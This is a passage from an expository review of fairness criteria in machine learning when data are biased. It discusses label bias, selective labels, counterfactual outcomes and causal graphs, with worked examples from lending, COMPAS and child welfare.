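The first condition holds if rejecting the people whom the best classifier accepts would add more recorded errors than it removes, across both groups. The second holds if accepting the people it rejects would also add more recorded errors than it removes. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold however severe the bias, provided that the data retain some of that group's positives and negatives and that some of its positives keep their labels. The conditions can fail when the groups are similar in size. For example, if each group has 500 people, η is 30%, and 90% of the disadvantaged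 group's positives are relabelled, the constrained algorithm rejects everyone.

Equalized odds, by contrast, excludes the best classifier when labels are biased, because each good worker whom the classifier accepts but the data record as bad counts as a false positive. In the hiring example, the best classifier's recorded false positive rates are 14% for one group and 37% for the other. Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity fails too, but their counterexample removes positives from the data instead of relabelling them. Relabelling alone doesn't change the share of each group that a classifier accepts, so the best classifier still meets demographic parity. The comparison is still 68 errors with 180, and demographic parity works.

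Another remedy is to give the disadvantaged group's positives more weight until its base rate matches the other group's. This works against either kind of bias alone, but Blum and Stangl show that the two can cancel out in the base rate. Suppose the group has 1,000 people, 250 of them positive. If two thirds of the negatives are removed and half of the positives are relabeled as negative, the data contain 500 people, 125 with a positive label. The recorded base rate is still 25%, so the remedy changes nothing, although half of the positives have the wrong label.

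### What the equal base rates contribute

Blum and Stangl say they avoid the impossibility results by assuming equal true base rates, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic in some settings. Without this assumption, the constraint can exclude the best classifier even when every label is correct. Suppose the best classifier accepts 50% of one group and 30% of the other, with η still at 20%. The true base rates are then 50% and 38%, and the classifier's true positive rates are 80% and 63%. Forcing the true positive rates to be equal would make the classifier less accurate. The result therefore applies within one of the theorem's exceptions and doesn't show how to avoid the impossibility when true base rates differ.

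The model also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to a person's features. If the prejudiced manager mainly marked down good workers from certain schools, the recorded true positive rate would no longer match the actual one, as happened when police patrolled the neighbourhoods that the classifier flagged.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let the probability η vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half, but this version still assumes equal true base rates. Their proof relies on these kinds of bias preserving the ranking of people within a group. If records miss half of a group's positives at random, someone with a 60% chance of being positive has a 30% chance of being recorded as positive, and someone with a 40%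 chance has a 20% chance. The ranking is unchanged, so the designer only needs to find the right cut-off for that group.

The result also covers arbitrary populations and restricted families of classifiers. In that setting, a fairness constraint can recover a fair classifier that biased labels have hidden, but only if the most accurate classifier in the family already satisfies equal opportunity on the true data and is robust in a technical sense.

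### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can measure the effect of label bias by adding errors to a dataset. Wick, Panda and Tristan did this in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) and found that the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy can disappear when the evaluation accounts for the bias in the labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments on seven datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's training labels from favourable to unfavourable, left the test data unchanged, and repeated each experiment ten times.

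The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points, for different shares of flipped labels. The last column shows how well the other features predict a person's group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Data and disadvantaged group | None flipped | 20% | 80% | All | Group revealed by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
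| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income, unmarried people | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Local crime rates, non-white | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, African-American | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, non-white | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |

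In the income data, flipping a fifth of the labels raised the gap for women from 8 points to 21. In the COMPAS data, flipping every favourable label barely changed the gap. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to *proxies*, features that reveal a person's group. When proxies are strong, a model can apply the false pattern to the disadvantaged group alone. When they are weak, as in the COMPAS data, the errors lower the true positive rate of both groups, so the gap can stay small even when both rates fall a lot.

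The test data are clean only in that the researchers added no errors to them. The COMPAS test labels are still arrest records, which may already contain errors, so the experiment measures only the effect of the errors the researchers added.

The same study casts doubt on the common remedy of collecting more data on the disadvantaged group. When the researchers removed that group from the training data, the gap barely changed in most datasets. When 20% of the group's favourable labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons, although the differences were often no larger than the variation between runs.

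### When a fairness constraint relies on the wrong labels

A constraint that uses outcomes can equalize only what the labels record. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that trace the outline of an object in a picture in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. In one experiment on face photographs, they shrank the outlines that served as labels for some of the women and left the men's alone. They then scored the model by how much its outlines overlapped with the labels, and compared these scores with its scores on the original outlines.

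With half of the women's labels shrunk, the gap between men and women was 11.4 points on the altered labels and 5.5 on the original ones. With three quarters shrunk, the gap rose to 17.0 on the original labels but fell to 10.0 on the altered ones, so an auditor with only the altered labels would have reported an improvement.

Parikh and colleagues also trained models with penalties for violating demographic parity or equalized odds. The penalties sometimes helped, and any harm was small. On the faces, with half of the women's labels altered, the true gap was 5.6 to 5.8 points with the penalties and 5.5 without them. On photographs of skin lesions, where they assigned looser outlines to half of the darker-skinned patients, the penalties cut the true gap from 19.6 points to between 13.1 and 13.9, but average quality fell by about two points. On images of cells, the gap narrowed and quality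 rose slightly.

The paper's own method did much better on the faces, reducing the gap to 0.5 points and raising average quality from 93.1 to 96.8. It trains the model to recognize each group's style of labelling and then to draw every outline in the style of a reference group. Someone has to choose that reference group, and if that group's labels are the wrong ones, the method will spread the error to all the other groups.

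### A reanalysis of COMPAS

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that fairness constraints seem to reduce accuracy only because researchers measure accuracy against arrests, which are racially biased. A model that predicts arrests less well might predict offending just as well or better.

They first compared the COMPAS scores of black defendants with those of similar people from other groups. One method gave more weight to people whose traits were rare in their group, another matched each person with someone with similar traits, and a third used a machine-learning technique called a causal forest. They report that black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method, and conclude that race causes higher scores. Elsewhere in the article, they describe the same figures as a gap in recidivism rates, so it isn't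 clear what the percentages measure.

Matching supports a causal claim only if it accounts for every other trait that differs between the groups and affects the score. The article says that the comparison controls for criminal history, but its list of variables leaves criminal history out. The list includes sex, year of birth, marital status, legal and custody status, and the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score. Differences in prior arrests are an obvious alternative explanation for at least part of the gap.

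Adding more variables would not settle the matter either. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that COMPAS does not use race as an input. Two people with identical inputs therefore get identical scores, and matching on all the inputs would reduce the gap to zero. If a tool gives one point per prior arrest, and two groups average three arrests and two, matching on age leaves a gap of one point and matching on arrests leaves none. The size of the gap depends on which inputs the analyst leaves out, and we can't tell from either figure whether the extra arrest reflects more offending or more policing. ProPublica's own regression did control for criminal history and still found higher scores for black defendants, but the same problem applies to any inputs it omitted.

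A standard model trained on these ratings also made the disparity worse. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. This can happen even when the labels are perfectly accurate. For example, 60% of one group and 40% of another might have a high-risk label. If a model knows only which group each person belongs to, its most accurate yes/no prediction is high risk for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

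### What the constraints did to accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained models under fairness constraints. With demographic parity, accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for black defendants and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. The models were tested against COMPAS's own ratings, so accuracy here means agreement with COMPAS, not success in predicting arrests.

They also compared the models' predictions with records of what people did over the following two years. The article defines a "positive" as a high-risk prediction in one place and a low-risk one in another, but the counts fit only the second definition. Read that way, they give these results:

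| | Black, no constraint | Black, demographic parity | Others, no constraint | Others, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk | 65% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Recorded reoffenders rated low risk | 41% | 95% | 69% | 96% |
| Predictions that match the records | 73% | 59% | 76% | 72% |

The model achieved parity by rating almost everyone as low risk. This falls under the theorem's exception for predictors that meet the criteria because they are nearly useless.

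Correcting biased arrest records is unlikely to make this model look more accurate. If police miss many offences by white people, there are more reoffenders than the records show, and the model rated nearly all of the unrecorded ones as low risk too. Counting them would make the model look less accurate. It would look more accurate only if many of the recorded reoffenders had done nothing wrong, or nothing that a court should care about. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that courts should be concerned with violent crime, and many new arrests are for lesser offences. But they did not measure how well the model predicts violence, so they have argued, but not shown, that the constraint causes no real loss of accuracy.

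Their results for equalized odds support them better. The constraint barely reduced overall accuracy, even when judged by arrests. The share of predictions that matched the records fell from 74.6% to 74.2% among black defendants and from 78.5% to 77.5% among everyone else. Although the constrained model did not fully equalize the error rates, it wrongly rated 27 black defendants as high risk instead of 96, and wrongly rated 133 as low risk instead of 62. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release someone who reoffends.

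### How far arrests misstate offending

The evidence that police arrest black offenders more readily is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users and 29% of drug arrests. If both figures are right, there are nearly three times as many drug arrests per black user as per non-black user.

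Many researchers have treated arrests for violent crime as a fairly reliable measure of offending, partly because the racial makeup of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of the people arrested. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this assumption using police reports from 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white, which left about 3.5 million. For each type of crime, they calculated the share of reported offences that led to an arrest.

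Within states, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Most of this difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of violent offenders were black. The paper suggests that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against black victims, and that black communities with a history of mistreatment by police may be less willing to cooperate with them.

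These data leave out crimes that nobody reported. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and even the direction of the estimated effect of race depended on which crimes they included. They also describe a study by Lantz and Wenger of incidents that black and white people committed together, which holds many of those circumstances fixed. In those incidents, police were slightly more likely to arrest the black offender. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the same study for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest black people for an offence, so the size of that result is also in dispute.

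The direction of the label bias therefore depends on the crime. In this section's opening example, white offenders would be group A for drug offences, because police detect fewer of them, but black offenders would probably be group A for robbery. The Broward label combines new arrests for many kinds of offence, so errors in both directions partly cancel, and the net error depends on which offences each group commits. Even within one type of crime, a single correction for race could go wrong. If arrest rates for assault are low mainly in certain places, raising the estimated risk of every black defendant to compensate would overstate the risk of those who live elsewhere.

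## What changes if outcomes are seen only for some people?

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. Unlike the arrests in the previous section, the recorded labels may all be correct, but an earlier decision determined which people have one.

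Sometimes the missing outcome is a fact that nobody has checked, such as whether an untested patient has a disease. A rejected loan applicant has no loan to repay, so the missing outcome can only be whether the applicant would have repaid one. A decision can also change an outcome that is recorded, as when a pupil who was going to fail gets a tutor and passes. The school's records are then complete, but they don't show how the pupil would have done without the tutor. The same calculations apply to the patient and the loan applicant, but when the decision changes the outcome, the error rates have to be defined differently.

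### A lender that turned away part of one group

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, applied for loans, and the bank had one signal, high or low, about each applicant. In each group, 500 applicants had a high signal, and 80% of them would have repaid a loan. The other 500 had a low signal, and 40% of them would have repaid. The true base rate of repayment was therefore 60% in both groups. The bank lent to everyone in group A but only to high-signal applicants in group B, so its records cover 1,000 borrowers from group A, of whom 60% repaid, and 500 from group B, of whom 80% repaid.

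The bank now considers using one rule for both groups: approve applicants with a high signal and nobody else. In each group, this rule approves 400 of the 600 people who would repay and 100 of the 400 who would not. An analyst who tests it on past borrowers gets different results for group B:

| | True, both groups | Recorded, group A | Recorded, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 60% | 80% |
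| Share approved | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| True positive rate | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Among all applicants, the rule satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency. In the records, it seems to approve every bad risk in group B but only a quarter of those in group A. This is because group B's records include only people with a high signal, all of whom the rule approves. They leave out the 500 people it would reject, including the 300 it would be right to reject.

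The records still give the correct PPV because the past lender selected people by the same signal that the rule uses. PPV concerns only the people whom the rule approves, and the records contain all of them. The PPV calculated from the records would be wrong if the lender had also used information that the records leave out. Suppose loan officers had interviewed the high-signal applicants in group B and rejected 100 who seemed unreliable, 60 of whom would have defaulted. The records would then contain 400 borrowers, of whom 360 repaid, and the rule's PPV would appear to be 90%.

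If the bank had instead chosen half of group B by lottery, the rates within each group would be right, apart from chance, and only the proportions of the two groups would be wrong. Even then, a fairness constraint can seem to improve accuracy merely because it happens to give the under-represented group more weight, as Asiaee and Aryan (2026) show in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*.

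### Fairness corrections that use incomplete records

A designer who trusted the bank's records might try to equalize the true positive rates by randomly refusing a third of the high-signal applicants in group B. Group B's recorded rate would fall from 100% to 66.7%, matching group A's. But its actual rate would fall from 66.7% to 44.4%, because the 200 low-signal applicants who would repay get no loans either. The two groups' actual rates were equal before this change, and it would put group B, which the bank had already treated more harshly, 22 points behind.

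Kallus and Zhou (2018) gave an early general account of this problem in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. *Residual unfairness* is the gap that remains in the whole population after a designer has equalized the rates in the records. It equals the difference between the groups in how much the records overstate the true positive rate. Here the records overstate it by 22 points for group B and not at all for group A, so the gap is 22 points. When a lender screens one group more strictly, the people it accepts from that group are comparatively strong applicants, so a cut-off that two thirds of the good borrowers among them pass will exclude more than a third of the good applicants in the whole group. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, equalizing the recorded rates disadvantages the same group as the original decisions did.

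They also simulated 100,000 loan applicants, using a score that predicted repayment correctly for both borrowers and rejected applicants. Whatever cut-off they chose for the advantaged group, the matching cut-off for the disadvantaged group was stricter when they calculated it from past borrowers than when they used all applicants. Giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants can fix this, but it requires data on every applicant's characteristics.

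Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study a lender that keeps updating its policy while borrowers' credit scores change. If such a lender calculates true positive rates using only its own borrowers, the rates will always be equal, at 100% in each group, because it approved all of those borrowers.

One possible repair is to train a model that predicts the missing labels. Valdrighi and colleagues show how its mistakes affect the result:

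observed TPR = true TPR × (1 − r × e / b)

Here r is the share of the group that the lender rejects, e is how much the model overestimates the repayment rate of the rejected people, and b is the group's base rate once the model has filled in the missing labels. The predictions change the total number of people who count as good borrowers but not the number of approved people who repaid, so the factor in brackets is the true base rate divided by b.

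The past lender's true positive rate in group B was 66.7%. If the model predicts that 60% of the rejected applicants would have repaid, when in fact 40% would have, then r is 0.5, e is 0.2 and b is 0.7. The factor is 0.857, and the observed rate is 57.1%. If the model predicts that none of them would have repaid, the factor is 1.5 and the observed rate is 100%, the same as if the bank had ignored them. An algorithm designed to shrink the observed gap may therefore shrink it through the model's errors, without benefiting the applicants.

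To limit those errors, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate them from past borrowers, weighted to resemble the people the lender rejects. The method requires *overlap*, which means that every kind of applicant the lender might reject must have had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. The bank in the example fails this condition because it never lent to low-signal members of group B. It could apply group A's 40% repayment rate to them, but only by assuming that a low signal means the same thing in both groups, which it cannot confirm from its records.

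Their algorithm, SELLF, keeps approving some risky applicants to learn about them. They tested it in a simulated loan market where a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Four other algorithms, which either ignored fairness or measured it only on approved people, left gaps of 30 to 41 points in true positive rates. SELLF left a gap of 3 points, and another algorithm, which was given every hidden label, left a gap of 5. SELLF reduced the gap, but it also made less money. Starting with 1,000 units, it finished with 1,246, while an algorithm designed only to maximize profit finished with 1,625.

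Two other simulations gave less clear results. One simulated bail decisions with COMPAS data and compared accuracy between groups. SELLF left a gap of 5 points, and the four other algorithms left gaps of 6 to 13. But a competing algorithm left a larger gap with access to the hidden labels (8 points) than without it (6 points), so missing labels cannot be the whole explanation. In the other simulation, of school admissions, SELLF and the algorithm with access to the hidden labels both left gaps of 12 points, and no algorithm reached the target of 5.

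### What the records establish without further assumptions

Without further assumptions about the 500 people the bank rejected in group B, the group's true base rate could be anything from 40% to 90%. The proposed rule's true positive rate could be anything from 44% to 100%, and its false positive rate from 17% to 100%. Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range.

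Incomplete records can still show that a rule is worse than it needs to be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies the *fairness–accuracy frontier*, the set of results where no other rule can improve either group's accuracy or fairness without making another of the three worse. When nothing is known about how the earlier decisions were made, its results cover outcomes with two values, and they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity. Demographic parity does not depend on outcomes, so the missing labels create uncertainty only about accuracy.

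The paper's test fills in every missing label in the way that most favours the current rule. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, including 100 of a type that the current rule rejects. In each group, an earlier lender approved 60 of those 100, and 54 repaid. The test assumes that the other 40 would all have defaulted. Rejecting all 100 is then wrong 54 times, and approving them all is wrong 46 times. If some of the 40 would have repaid, rejection is wrong even more often. Approving all 100 therefore prevents at least eight errors in each group. It also raises both groups' approval rates by 10 percentage points, so the gap between them stays the same.

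If only 40 of the 60 borrowers had repaid, the missing outcomes would determine whether approving everyone or rejecting everyone led to fewer errors. If the 40 people with missing outcomes would all have defaulted, rejecting everyone would be wrong 40 times and approving everyone 60 times. If they would all have repaid, rejecting everyone would be wrong 80 times and approving everyone 20 times.

The paper proves that whenever a rule fails the test, there is one alternative rule that, whatever the missing labels are, makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in approval rates. Among other conditions, the proof requires the records to include both repayments and defaults for every combination of characteristics. To identify the frontier exactly, the analyst must assume both overlap and that labels are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics,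 those with and without labels have the same outcomes on average. A lender that chose borrowers partly by lottery could meet both assumptions, but one that relied on interviews probably could not. Applications to real data are still in progress, so it is not yet known how often actual records are informative enough to show that a rule fails the test.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 30,000 such calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was whether someone called about the family again within six months. This outcome is known for every family, but an investigation may have prevented a second call. A tool trained on these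 records may therefore treat families as low-risk because investigators helped them.

Coston and colleagues propose defining error rates by the outcome a person would have under a baseline decision, which is usually to do nothing. The true positive rate is then the share flagged among people who would have the bad outcome without help. The false positive rate, PPV and calibration change in the same way. These definitions consider a different decision about the same person, whose race and sex stay fixed.

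They illustrate the need for this with a tool that perfectly predicts which pupils would fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring always works, but it clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose that 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, and that 20 of those boys get one and pass. The tool flags 40 pupils of each sex. In the records, the tool had flagged 20 of the 80 boys who passed, a false positive rate of 25%, while the rate for girls is zero, even though the tool made no mistakes about who needed help.

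The Allegheny data contain a similar effect. Coston and colleagues tested a model that predicted risk without investigation. It was well calibrated for black and white families against their estimates of what would happen without investigation, but looked badly calibrated against the recorded outcomes because agencies investigated black families more often. The choice of outcome also affects which children get help. At the county's existing rate of investigation, a model trained on recorded outcomes would have dismissed nearly half the cases in which social workers later removed a child from home, compared with 27% for the model of risk without investigation.

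Equalizing the recorded error rates can make matters worse. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, describe a school district where 60% of minority pupils who need a tutor have one, compared with 40% of majority pupils. A tool flags 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded passes in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds in the records. If tutoring always works, then of every 100 minority pupils who need help, the 60 with a tutor pass, and the tool flags 6 of them. It also flags 32 of the 40 who have no tutor and fail, making 38 in all. The same calculation gives 52 for the majority. If the district then assigned tutors according to the tool, the share of pupils in need who had one would fall from 60% to 38% in the minority and rise from 40% to 52% in the majority.

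Coston and colleagues prove that equal recorded rates imply equal baseline rates only when a balance condition holds, and they see little reason to expect it to hold in practice. In one of their simulations, people who would have a bad outcome without help had an average risk score of 0.50 in both groups. After a standard correction equalized the recorded rates, that average fell to 0.42 in the group that usually got help and 0.36 in the group that often did not.

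When a family is investigated, nobody can observe what would have happened without the investigation, so analysts have to estimate it from similar families that were not investigated. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome, and if every kind of family had some chance of not being investigated.

Mishler and colleagues made these assumptions to estimate what COMPAS's error rates would be if every defendant in Broward County had been released before trial. They counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released. Among defendants who would have had no new arrest if released, COMPAS had rated an estimated 43% of black defendants and 24% of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica's figures were 45% and 23%, so detention does not seem to explain the gap. But the estimates adjust only for race, sex,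 age, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and the COMPAS rating, and Mishler and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS from them.

They also developed a method that randomly changes some of a tool's ratings to achieve *counterfactual equalized odds*, which means equal true and false positive rates for the outcome under the baseline decision. To bring both gaps in the COMPAS error rates to about 5 percentage points or less, the method lowered 9% of the higher-risk ratings of black defendants and raised 23% of the low-risk ratings of white defendants. The estimated share of wrong predictions rose from 36% to 39%.

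### Whether the criteria still conflict

The impossibility remains when error rates are defined by a baseline outcome. Mishler and colleagues note that any two of the three families of criteria are incompatible, except under very restrictive conditions, whichever outcome defines them. But the choice of outcome determines which base rates matter. In the example with boys and girls, 40% of each would fail without a tutor, so a tool can meet all the criteria for that outcome even though the recorded failure rates are 20% and 40%.

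The reverse can also happen. Suppose that 40% of one group and 20% of another would fail without tutoring, and that tutoring prevents half of the failures in the first group and none in the second. Both groups then have a recorded failure rate of 20%, so the criteria are compatible when the outcome is recorded failure, but they conflict when the outcome is failure without tutoring.

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, consider what would happen under each possible decision, not only the baseline. For a judge deciding whom to detain before trial, they classify people as "safe" if they would commit no new crime whether detained or released, "preventable" if they would commit one only if released, and "dangerous" if they would commit one either way. They also allow for people who would commit one only if detained. *Principal fairness* requires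 that, within each type, the judge detain the same share of people from every group.

Imai and Jiang prove that if the groups contain the same mix of types, a decision that meets principal fairness also meets demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency for the recorded outcomes. The recorded base rates are then also equal, which is a known exception to the impossibility theorems, derived here from a new condition. They expect the mix to differ between groups in many settings, because racial discrimination affects people's social and economic circumstances, which affect what they would do if released or detained.

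Principal fairness can conflict with counterfactual equalized odds when groups have different mixes of dangerous people, who would offend whether or not they are detained, and preventable people, who would offend only if released. In Imai and Jiang's example, the judge detains 80% of dangerous people and 50% of preventable people in both groups. Group A has 150 dangerous and 140 preventable people, and group B has 100 and 160. The judge therefore detains 66% of the people in group A who would offend if released, and 62% in group B. The two criteria agree if nobody can commit a crime in detention, but Imai and Jiang report that some detainees in their own data did.

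## Does the cause of a group difference decide which criterion fits?

In the last two sections, each flaw in the data undermined some fairness criteria but not others. When police detected offenders in one group more often, the error rates in the records were misleading, but demographic parity still held. When a lender chose borrowers by the same signal as the proposed rule, the rule's recorded PPV was still right. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) claim that, in general, we can tell which criterion to check in such cases if we know what caused the groups to differ in the data. Their argument relies on another standard of fairness, which concerns individuals.

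### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor *counterfactually fair* if it would have treated a person the same way had that person belonged to a different group. This counterfactual changes the person's group, whereas those in the previous section changed only the decision, such as whether a pupil got a tutor. The idea resembles a test in American employment law. In a 2020 decision quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), the Supreme Court told judges to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes.

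The definition needs a causal model, which is a causal graph with an equation for each variable. Let A be a person's group, X their recorded features, and U the *background variables*, which are unrecorded causes that group does not affect. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group a, every other group a′ and every prediction y,

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

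Both sides describe the same person, so both condition on that person's actual features and group. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst infers U from what is known about the person, changes A in the equations, and calculates the resulting features and prediction.

One of Kusner and colleagues' examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. For a numerical version, suppose the insurer uses a car's sportiness instead of its color, and sportiness equals the owner's aggression, plus 2 points if the owner belongs to group A. A driver in group A with a car rated 7 has an aggression of 5, and outside the group would have bought a car rated 5. An insurer that charges $100 per point of sportiness would charge this driver $700, but only $500 if the driver were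 outside the group, which is counterfactually unfair. An insurer that first subtracts 2 points for members of group A would charge $500 either way. This adjustment requires knowing the driver's group, so leaving group out of the calculation can make a predictor less fair. The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that group does not affect.

### Three causes and their matching criteria

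Anthis and Veitch divide a person's features into those that group membership affects and those that it doesn't. A counterfactually fair predictor can depend only on the unaffected features, so the causal graph shows which criteria the predictor will meet. They also assume that nothing else in the graph causes group membership. They consider three ways group and label could become associated.

**Measurement error.** Suppose race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one:

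unaffected features → true outcome → recorded label ← group

The recorded label is a collider that blocks the only path between the unaffected features and group, so predictions based on those features are independent of group and satisfy demographic parity. Conditioning on the recorded label opens the path, so equalized odds fails. Calibration also fails, because group directly affects the label even when the features are held fixed.

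**Selection on the label.** Suppose a hospital has data only on people who had a lab test, and that both having the disease and being well-off make a test more likely:

lab results ← disease → tested ← group

"Tested" is a collider on the path between group and lab results. Because the data contain only tested people, that path is open and demographic parity fails. Conditioning on disease blocks the path again, so equalized odds holds. Calibration fails because selection links disease and group even among people with the same lab results. The same criteria hold and fail if the features cause the disease instead of resulting from it.

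**Selection on predictors.** Suppose a bank has data only on its own customers, and that people's finances and group both affect whether they become customers:

group → customer ← finances → repayment

Here finances lie between group and repayment. Among people with the same finances, group does not help predict repayment, so calibration holds. Demographic parity fails because selection links group to finances, and equalized odds fails because that link remains among people with the same repayment outcome.

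The pattern can also be explained without graphs. In all three cases, without bias, group would be unrelated to both the unaffected features and the true outcome, and a well-calibrated score based on those features would meet all three criteria. Errors in labels don't change anyone's score, so demographic parity still holds. Selection on the label changes how many positives and negatives each group has in the data, but not how the score is distributed among positives or among negatives. Selection on predictors changes how many people get each score, but not how often people with that score have the outcome.

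In the third result, the match with calibration holds for a score equal to the repayment rate among people with the same finances, but not for every decision based on that score. The proof shows that group and label are independent given the unaffected features, and then treats this as independence given the prediction. But a yes/no decision contains less information than those features, and applying a cut-off to a calibrated score can break predictive parity. A bank that approves customers by such a cut-off may therefore be counterfactually fair and still fail predictive parity.

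### Accuracy where the bias is absent

Requiring fairness usually makes a predictor fit its training data less well. If bias produced part of the pattern in those data, however, a good fit is the wrong goal. Anthis and Veitch compare predictors in a target population without the bias. They take the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest expected error in the biased data, and prove that no predictor of any kind has a lower expected error in the target population, under either of two conditions:

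- The bias is selection on predictors.
- The bias is selection on the label, and the overall share of positives is the same in the biased data as in the target population.

Under selection on predictors, people with the same unaffected features have the outcome equally often in both populations, so what the predictor learns from one population holds in the other. Selection on the label can change those rates. For example, a lab test might come back positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people. If half the people in the data are sick, 80% of those who test positive are sick. If only a fifth of the target population is sick, 50% of those who test positive are sick. The second condition rules out this change in rates.

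The theorem leaves out measurement error because the training data contain only recorded labels. A predictor trained on them estimates a person's chance of having a recorded offence. How that relates to the chance of an actual offence depends on how the errors arise. Removing the influence of group membership does not correct errors that both groups share.

Anthis and Veitch tested their results on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's income. They assigned each person to one of two invented groups and, in one group, changed each person's race to "Other" with 80% probability, so that group membership affected a feature. They then introduced each kind of bias separately. The naive predictor used all the features and the group. The counterfactually fair predictor averaged the naive predictions for a person as a member of each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the target population.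 The first three columns of numbers show the fair predictor's gaps between groups in the biased data, and the others show accuracy in the target population.

| Bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap | Accuracy, naive | Accuracy, fair | Accuracy, trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | -0.0005 | 0.0906 | -0.8158 | 0.8031 | 0.8204 | 0.8674 |
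| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | -0.0021 | 0.2225 | 0.8566 | 0.8663 | 0.8655 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 | 0.8700 | 0.8699 | 0.8680 |

The gap for the matching criterion was close to zero each time, while the gaps for the other criteria ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. The fair predictor was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the naive one under measurement error and 1 point more accurate under selection on the label. Under measurement error, the fair predictor was still almost 5 points less accurate than a predictor trained on unbiased data, so leaving that case out of the theorem is justified. Under selection on predictors, the fair and naive predictors were equally accurate, as the graph would lead us to expect, because group adds no information once the features are known and even the naive predictor gains no accuracy by using it.

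Because the researchers invented the groups and added the biases themselves, the data fit the graphs by design. The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it gives no evidence that they hold for any real group.

### What this does to the impossibility

The criteria still conflict in the biased data, where base rates differ, and the fair predictor in the experiment failed two of them every time. But someone who accepts one of the graphs needs only the criterion that matches it, and can attribute a fair predictor's failures on the other criteria to the bias.

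In the dispute over COMPAS, the right criterion depends on why the groups' recorded base rates differ. If the measurement-error graph is right, ProPublica and Northpointe were both checking criteria that even a fair tool would fail. The relevant criterion would be demographic parity, which COMPAS clearly fails. If the difference came only from selection on predictors, Northpointe's criterion would have been closer to the right one.

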